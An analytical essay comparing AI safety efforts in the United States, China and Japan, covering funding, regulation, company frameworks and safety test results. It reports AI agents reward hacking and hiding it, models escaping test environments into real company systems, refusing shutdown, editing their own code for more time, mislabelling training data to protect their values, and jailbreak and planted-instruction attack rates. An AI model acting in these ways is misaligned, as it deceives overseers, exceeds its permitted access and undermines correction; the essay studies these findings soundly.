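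A second law from 2016 covers foreign organisations. They must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, so an American donor who wants to fund safety research in Beijing can't just send the money directly. The police oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad before the law, and the same share from within China within a few years.

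The type of donor also matters. Individuals gave 67 per cent of American donations in 2023, while companies gave 77 per cent of Chinese ones. AI safety developed in the West because a few rich people funded an idea that most others thought was silly. A company's charitable foundation has little reason to fund such an idea, especially if the company needs the government's goodwill.

Japan's independent safety groups are also few and small, even though foreign donors can fund them without police supervision, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Japan has no leading AI company whose newly rich employees might pay for such work, and most of the field's discussions take place in English. China might therefore have only a modest independent sector even if its government repealed both laws.

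Donations are only part of the funding for AI safety. In China the state pays for most public safety work, through bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and companies in all three countries pay their own safety staff. According to Mint (2026), Tang Jie told employees of his company Zhipu (now Z.ai) that it would invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. That would be several times what Western donors give to AI safety each year, if Zhipu spent it. Tang announced the plan together with a two-year programme to build self-improving systems.

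### Careers

A graduate in San Francisco or London can have a well-paid career in AI safety. ChinaTalk describes such work in China as more of a hobby, because there are few jobs outside poorly funded PhD programmes and a handful of state bodies. None of the large state institutions works mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produces about a tenth of China's papers on the safety of advanced AI, also trains its own models.

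In China, universities do much of the safety work that non-profits do in the West. Tsinghua University in Beijing opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, and speakers at the launch named centres in Berkeley and London as their models. Labenz estimates that researchers in English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. By that estimate, China is not far behind with 50 to 60 a month, and the topics are often nearly the same.

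The countries differ more in who does safety work than in how many papers they publish on it. A young American can leave university, join a tiny non-profit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor any company cares about. Yudkowsky never went to university. A Chinese professor has to satisfy superiors, a department and a state funder. If junior researchers are still as reluctant to contradict their seniors as Goertzel found in 2009, fewer of them will pursue strange questions about safety.

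Independent jobs also make it easier to leave a company and criticise it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his warning reached most of the American press. Colville notes that many Chinese AI companies have no policy for protecting whistleblowers. An engineer who resigned from one in protest would have fewer places to publish and far fewer places to work.

Japan has a small AI safety community. Since 2015, Hiroshi Yamakawa and other researchers have run a non-profit that aims to build AGI modelled on the human brain and in harmony with humanity. Others set up the AI Alignment Network in 2023 to connect Japanese and foreign researchers. The government's safety institute has created only a few dozen jobs, and it borrows many of its staff from companies and other agencies, as ICOT did with its engineers in the 1980s.

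### What companies promise and publish

Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that called for stronger precautions as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote similar ones. These documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, typically list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe how the company will test for them and respond if it finds them.

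At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and none was Japanese. Other Chinese companies signed later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had done what it promised. Labenz found no improvement a year later. His best guess is that Chinese companies consider it the government's job to set standards, and that a company would overstep by publishing its own.

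There is some evidence for his guess. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through a national industry alliance, according to China Daily. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a safety framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no system should cross. Its director, Zhou Bowen, says that safety and capability should rise at the same rate. Labenz thought safety in Chinese AI clearly lagged behind capability, and the people he met mostly agreed.

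Companies can, however, withdraw the promises in their published frameworks. Anthropic has since dropped the strictest part of its policy, the commitments to take particular steps if a model reached particular thresholds. Chinese companies never made commitments of that kind. American and Chinese companies therefore differ more in their published documents than in what they have bound themselves to do.

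Test results are a better guide than promises, and Chinese companies publish few of them. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 came with safety results specific to that model, and nine of those had them by launch day. None of the major developers had published tests of a leading text model that covered hacking, biology and loss of control.

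The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are. Companies release many small variants that nobody would expect them to test separately, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison. Labenz counted by company instead of by model and found that five of the ten leading Chinese developers publish some safety evaluations. Others test in private, reportedly including DeepSeek. But outsiders can't check private tests, and it is hard to explain by counting differently why no leading Chinese model has a complete set of published results.

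Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority at most leading Chinese laboratories. Several people there also complained that US chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for testing. This is plausible, since a company with few chips will want to use them for training, but people who want more chips also have a motive to say it.

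Chinese developers have started to change their safety practices. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a research group in Beijing and Singapore, reported this autumn that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and that Moonshot had limited its Kimi model's ability to attack computers. All three changes came after Chinese models had become quite good at hacking.

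Openness about accidents also differs, though American companies don't set a good example. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face, and OpenAI then published its own account. Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu did publish a list of software flaws its model had found, but later took it off its website and said that future ones would go into state databases. Chinese technical papers discuss some misbehaviour by AI agents, and DeepSeek's have been fairly frank, but each company decides how much to include.

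Japanese companies have mostly followed an international process that their own government started. During its 2023 presidency of the G7, Japan led the drafting of a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank and several others have since published reports on how they follow it, as have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Japanese reports are largely about managing ordinary business risks, which makes sense because these companies' models are far from the frontier. Sakana AI has dealt more directly with self-improving systems. When it presented The AI Scientist in 2024, the company disclosed that the system had sometimes edited its own code to give itself more time, and advised users to run it in isolation.

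### China's rules

AI companies in China deal with their regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, every week and sometimes every day. Before they offer most new AI services to the public, they have to register them and pass a series of tests, first with provincial officials and then with national ones. In 2023 the government held back Chinese rivals to ChatGPT for about six months while it wrote the standards, something no American government has done to leading American companies.

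In much of the testing, Chinese officials check whether a chatbot gives approved answers on political topics such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document about AI *anquan* may be about AI escaping human control, foreign spies or criticism of the party. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the American debate as safety versus speed and the Chinese debate as control versus speed. According to Lee, the researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI have much less power than the security and industry ministries.

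The rules also apply to services rather than models, so a company needs approval to offer a chatbot to the public but not to train one. This is sensible for problems such as scams or harmful advice, which arise when people use a product. It does much less about superintelligence, because a self-improving system could escape control inside the company months before anyone tried to register it.

Chinese officials know about the danger of losing control of AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, revises its AI safety framework every September. In the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. It cites models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test,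 or broke out of a test environment into real systems. One of the framework's five principles is that AI must always stay under human control.

The same document is voluntary, makes innovation and development the first priority, and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noted that the previous version was also voluntary, but thought it could be a preview of binding standards. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, officials are now drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, after a policy in May directed developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. But no Chinese rule yet requires extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

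China's safety institute also differs from the British and American ones. It is a network of existing organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem to have the structure to test advanced models itself. Other state bodies do some testing. The think tank CAICT, for instance, invited companies this year to register for its safety evaluations (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, wrote the article on AI strategy in Qiushi.

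### American and Japanese rules

The US government tests some advanced models at CAISI, but under an executive order of June 2026 companies take part voluntarily. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes a federal system with no single agency in charge. OpenAI has proposed requiring CAISI to test the most capable models, but without the power to block their release (discussed in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). President Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "SICK conspiracy" in September, but his government can still act abruptly, as it did when it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5.

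States have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed two other laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI for safety and one that creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he published recommendations that would go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists compulsory independent testing from training onwards, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

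If California adopted these proposals, it would have the law best suited to the risk of losing control of AI, because testing would begin before a company released anything. The law could cover much of America's frontier AI development, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California. But a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI. The precautions American developers are required to take could therefore change a lot within a year.

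Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly meant to promote AI. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials can investigate harmful cases, give guidance and ask companies to cooperate, but the law contains no fines. Its supporters expected Japanese companies to follow official advice anyway, as they often do. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The institute writes guides to testing and works with its foreign counterparts, but it has no power to stop a launch. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI included it in a list of institutes that could help set international standards.

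At present, only the Chinese government routinely decides whether a company may launch an AI product, and it uses that power mostly for purposes other than safety. Americans have thought harder about how to detect a system escaping control, but they have mostly left companies to decide how to respond.

### If a Chinese company were ahead

All of this describes China while it is several months behind the United States. Zilan Qian told reporters that people at American companies may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones because American AI is more advanced. Some Chinese engineers said the technology was too immature for an existential threat to feel close. Chan says Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI, but have so little computing power that they think takeoff is far away. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss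 of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

If these explanations are right, much of today's difference is irrelevant to the original argument. Suppose that a developer's care depends partly on its country and partly on how capable its models are:

$$\text{care} = a_c + b\,x$$

Here $a_c$ is the lasting effect of country $c$, $x$ is the capability of the developer's best model, and $b$ is how strongly concern follows capability. The gap between an American and a Chinese developer today is

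$$(a_{US} - a_{CN}) + b\,(x_{US} - x_{CN})$$

The second part of the difference exists only because the American models are better. But the odds of a safe transition depend on how each country's developer would behave if it were about to build superintelligence. Both would then have equally capable models, so only $a_{US} - a_{CN}$ would be left. If Chinese developers scored 30 points lower than American ones on some scale of care, and 20 of those points came from being behind, the lasting difference would be 10 points.

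Chinese concern has grown as AI has become more dangerous. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, and the head of China's security ministry later warned that critical infrastructure was vulnerable. Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in July. After the attack on Hugging Face, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator asked for special vigilance about models that break out of tests, and two weeks later the new framework included the problem. These models were American, which suggests that Chinese officials don't need an accident at home to become more concerned.

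Alarm doesn't always make people more careful, though. Beijing also responded to Mythos by pushing Chinese companies to match it, and Zhipu said in August that it had. A Chinese company that saw signs of superintelligence might test its system more thoroughly, or hurry because it assumed the Americans were seeing the same thing. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, told the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes the risk seriously but doesn't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

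The dates are the best evidence that capability doesn't fully explain the difference in safety practices. If it did, Chinese companies would trail American ones by about seven months in safety, as they do in models, but they trail by years. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy when its best model was Claude 2. Every leading Chinese developer now has a far more capable model, yet none of those that promised a safety framework in Seoul has published one.

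Chan's explanation holds up better against this test than Qian's, because it depends on what developers expect rather than on what their models can do now. A company with few chips might have a strong model and still think superintelligence is far off. But American developers worried long before they had anything dangerous. Altman made his remark about the end of humanity in 2015, when OpenAI had no product. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting them. Their concern came from an existing community of writers, donors and small non-profits, which has no counterpart in China.

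A Chinese developer could become alarmed about the risks in a week, but it would need much longer to build a good safety team. It would have few specialists to hire and few independent groups able to check its work. Foreign researchers publish many of their methods, which would help if the developer had time to adopt them. With several years' warning, the Chinese government could probably fix much of this shortage.

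Some lasting differences favour China. Its government held back the whole industry in 2023 and could do so again without companies suing. But officials can stop a dangerous project only if somebody tells them about it. Under Xi, the authorities have published less and less about emergencies, and Schaefer expects that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI accident, as it did with COVID-19. The developer's staff might also hesitate to report bad news to officials who had made the project a national priority.

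Chinese developers would probably be more careful if they were ahead than they are now, but still somewhat less careful than the best American ones. Perhaps half of the present gap would remain. Both of these are guesses, and they compare Chinese developers with Anthropic and OpenAI more than with the United States as a whole, because other American companies have been much less concerned with safety. There is even less evidence about Japan. A small Japanese company that found an unexpected shortcut to superintelligence would have no legal duty to test the system first, and its own habits would matter more than Japan's present institutions.

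## Do tests show that one country's AI systems behave more safely?

The best American models behave better than Chinese models in safety tests, as one would expect if American developers are more careful. But some American models behave worse than the Chinese models in the same tests, so it is more useful to know which company built a model than which country it came from. Japanese models rarely appear in these comparisons.

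Testers use "safe" to mean several things. They may mean that a model refuses to help criminals, or that it works honestly when nobody is attacking it. Some also credit a developer for publishing its results, although publication doesn't change how the model behaves. Honesty is the most relevant of these to losing control of a superintelligence, since a system that cheats its developers would be dangerous even if no criminal ever used it. Refusals matter less, because a government that owns a model can train them out of it.

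### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

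| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia (US), Zhipu and Moonshot (China) among them | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google (US) | 18.6% |
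| Grok 4.7 | xAI (US) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google (US) | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Zhipu's and Moonshot's models among the worst. They did worse than all the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table, but better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its place among the leaders is uncertain, but margins of error can't explain the gap between 4 and 50 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

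Even the best rate isn't very reassuring. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants the rate to be close to zero because agents have such opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities ($1-0.992^{100}$). At 4.1 per cent, the chance is about 98 per cent.

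The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a similar test called CheatBench in October. It records shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 per cent for Grok. Claude's figure is higher than in Gray Swan's test, presumably because the tasks offer different temptations. But in both tests, a Chinese model did badly and at least one American model did as badly or worse.

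Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents drifting into bad behaviour.

Earlier tests suggest that how a model is trained matters more than which country it comes from. In early 2025, Palisade Research had seven models play chess against a program much too strong for them. TIME reported that only OpenAI's o1-preview, an American model, and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese one, tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers. Both were among the first language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that rewards success. Older models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated only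 when researchers prompted them to.

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Reward hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it examined, including several generations of GPT and Claude, tried to cheat on its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

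### Companies or countries?

In Gray Swan's test, results for the American models alone span 62 percentage points. Two Google models are 55 points apart, a gap that national culture is unlikely to explain. However, the range is a slightly unfair measure because it tends to widen as testers add models, and this test included far more American models than Chinese ones. It also weights a small, cheap model the same as a company's best system.

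A fairer comparison asks which companies are likely to build superintelligence first. If company $i$ has a chance $w_i$ of being first, given that the first developer is American, and its best model cheats at rate $r_i$, then the expected rate is

$$R_{US} = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

If OpenAI had a 40 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, Anthropic 35, Google 20 and xAI 5, the expected American rate would be 5.9 per cent, well below that of any open-weight model in the test, including the Chinese ones. If xAI's chance were instead 30 per cent, with OpenAI at 30, Anthropic at 25 and Google at 15, the American rate would be 17.7 per cent, slightly worse than that of the best open-weight model. These chances are invented, but they show that the advantage of an American first developer depends on which American company is ahead.

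OpenAI and Anthropic currently have some of the most capable models as well as the lowest rates of cheating. On this evidence, the likely American and Chinese leaders do differ, though averaging the results for each country would hide the difference.

Part of that difference may exist because Chinese companies are behind. Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5. The best open-weight model's rate is 16.6 per cent, close to that of Opus 5. If Chinese companies improve as quickly as Anthropic did, most of the gap could disappear within a year or so. But a company can build a fairly advanced model without solving the problem, as xAI did with Grok 4.7.

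National bias among the testers probably doesn't explain the pattern either. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety are American, but Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, reached a similar ranking in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It found that GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control throughout a year. Risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell in areas including hacking.

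### Helping attackers

The models that score best at refusing dangerous requests also come from American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected scores from a set of tests at Stanford University. On the hardest test, HarmBench, where a perfect score is 1, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.66, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40. DeepSeek scored 0.25 below the American average of 0.72, a smaller gap than the 0.58 between the best and worst American models. The comparison also put DeepSeek at somewhat of a disadvantage, because R1 was months older than most of its rivals.

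CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a much larger difference in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by outsiders to divert them from their task.

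Newer Chinese models have the same weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's model gave harmful help in response to 0.3 per cent of direct requests, but up to 99.4 per cent under a simple attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but the Kimi result came from FAR.AI, a separate research organisation.

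*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) reports that FAR.AI also found xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro easy to jailbreak. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, the hardest and easiest models to break were both American. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra failed on 0.3 per cent of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed on 11.4 per cent.

Nvidia's model is open-weight, which suggests another explanation for the Chinese results. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can screen requests and answers with separate programs, and can fix a weakness quickly. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it without those programs or retrain it to stop refusing requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced such models. The contrast between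 China and the United States is therefore partly a contrast between open-weight and private models.

Gray Swan's results for planted instructions fit this explanation. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's model and 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. They succeeded only about 2 per cent of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Google had the best results here despite its poor record on cheating, so a good score on one kind of safety is a poor guide to the others.

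Openness explains the cheating results much less well, because the two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed. A Chinese company that built superintelligence might well keep it closed too. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has already done this with the more powerful version of its latest model. If the superintelligence stayed on the company's own computers, the company could use the same outside safeguards as OpenAI or Anthropic.

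Tests of ability are easy to mistake for tests of safety. In a joint assessment in July by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. But its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi's weaker hacking ability made it less dangerous, although its lack of effective safeguards added to the danger by letting anyone use it for attacks. The testers didn't set out to measure whether Kimi would deceive its developers.

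Moonshot responded to fears about hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released version scored 81.0 per cent at finding and exploiting software flaws, while a test version trained without this precaution scored 90.5 per cent. The precaution doubled the failure rate, but the released version was still very capable at hacking compared with Kimi K3, which had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web.

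Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures when the company announced this, because it hadn't yet published the model's parameters. Still, a Chinese company had accepted a lower score for the sake of safety during a race. Removing knowledge is also a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can retrain a model to stop refusing more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

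### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies instead of models. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven experts assessed nine developers on risk testing, safety frameworks, governance, openness, preparation for existential threats and handling of present harms. They used public information and companies' survey answers.

Seoul Shinmun's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) reports safety grades for nine AI companies. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F. American companies took the four highest places. Of the Chinese companies, Zhipu came fifth and Alibaba sixth, both ahead of xAI, and DeepSeek came eighth. None of the nine companies was Japanese.

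The index shows a national difference, but it partly measures companies' willingness to share information with an American non-profit. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company that tested carefully but told nobody would get a poor grade. The experts gave no company an A in any area, and the report called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". So the American companies are ahead mostly in areas other than preventing existential threats, the area that matters most for superintelligence.

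A good grade also doesn't guarantee that a company's models will be used for good purposes. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, but the experts also criticised it for "questionable military engagements". That criticism concerns harmful use by a government rather than loss of control.

Chinese disclosure has started to improve since the index came out. The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese safety results ended on 15 September, and 813 of the 857 releases had no safety disclosure of any kind, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). More recently, Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model that included independent tests for the most serious risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*,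 says it was the first major Chinese AI company to do this. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. These companies may have become more careful or begun to publish work they were already doing.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

American models caused the best-known accidents of 2026. Members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and it had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta also reported a case. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

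The closest Chinese case is milder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute but didn't try to enter any company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The news came from the American firm Frontier Security, not from Moonshot.

A simple count would make American AI look far more dangerous. However, the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on several things besides how well models behave:

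$$\text{disclosed incidents} = \text{risky runs} \times \text{incident rate} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share published}$$

If developers in country A carry out 1,000 risky runs and 1 per cent go wrong, there are ten incidents. If they notice 80 per cent of these and publish 75 per cent of those they notice, the public hears of six. If developers in country B carry out only 200 runs but 3 per cent go wrong, there are six incidents. If they notice 30 per cent and publish 30 per cent of those, the public will probably hear of one at most (0.54 on average). Judged by published incidents, country A would look about 11 times as bad, even though country B's models are three times as likely to misbehave.

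The United States probably resembles country A in some of these respects, since its companies have more computing power for running agents and their models are better at hacking. Nobody knows whether Chinese models have a higher incident rate than American ones. According to Mint, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese companies might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". If Chinese AI has had few accidents because it is less advanced, accidents will become more common as it improves.

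Hugging Face revealed the July attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part, so American openness shouldn't get too much credit. The incidents are also evidence of danger, since four of the leading American companies failed to keep their own models inside a test. They also make Gray Swan's ranking harder to interpret, because OpenAI's agents caused the most famous accident of the year in July, yet a new OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating four months later. Either OpenAI fixed a lot in between, or the test doesn't measure some of what went wrong.

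### From present models to superintelligence

Some evidence suggests that petty cheating matters. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer that can't stop its agents from faking a task probably isn't ready to control a superintelligence. A low rate of cheating is much weaker evidence that a developer is ready, since the harder problems may appear only in more capable systems.

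Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio reviewed 2,544 records of Kimi K3 at work. It found that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even when there was none, and spent much of its reasoning guessing what the task's author wanted. A model like that might behave well whenever a task looks like a test, and its good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

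Small changes in test conditions can also affect the results. Agarwal (2026) audited the same model in two set-ups, one hosted by Moonshot with reasoning and the provider's filter switched on, and the other hosted by an outside company with both switched off. The results differed so much that he considered single scores too unstable to guide policy, and comparisons between countries usually rely on such scores.

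Models that cheat currently often explain the cheat in their written reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that this happened in 72 per cent of cheating episodes. But Mazeika warns that developers may accidentally train models to hide their cheating, because a model that evades its monitors still gets the reward. Two companies could then report the same low cheating rate even though one had trained an honest model and the other had trained a model that hides its cheating.

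More worryingly, models from both countries have already shown signs of trying to influence training. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The July highlights that mention Grok's jailbreaks also report that America's Claude models, when judging training examples, knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86 per cent of the time if the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed.

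Omohundro predicted in 2008 that advanced systems would guard their goals in this way. A superintelligence that hid its goals well would pass every test its developers gave it, so the country with the best test results could have the system that is best at hiding its goals.

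## Does a national lead buy time for safety, or does the race use it up?

A developer that suspects its system is hiding its goals needs time to investigate, and the American lead of roughly seven months over China could provide some. But a country that tries to widen its lead may make its rivals hurry, and then it will feel pressure to hurry too. Both effects can happen at once, so whether a lead gives developers more time overall depends on which effect is larger.

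### Spending the lead

The best-known case for a lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month delay. With a two-month lead, he thought, the United States would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead regardless.

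Aschenbrenner didn't expect a treaty to solve the problem. He argued that once both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate, they would also see that a few months' lead could decide who dominated the world, and each would be tempted to cheat. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons and would have gained very little by secretly building a few more. If both had disarmed completely, those few weapons could have been decisive. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules.

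Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan assumes that China would wait quietly while the United States built a system that might disarm it, and that the US government would care about safety rules once it had won. They see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The present lead is also much closer to seven months than to two years, so a single six-month delay could use up nearly all of it.

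Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more cautious case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when studying alignment in the models then available was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He argued that today's models are good subjects for alignment research, and that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

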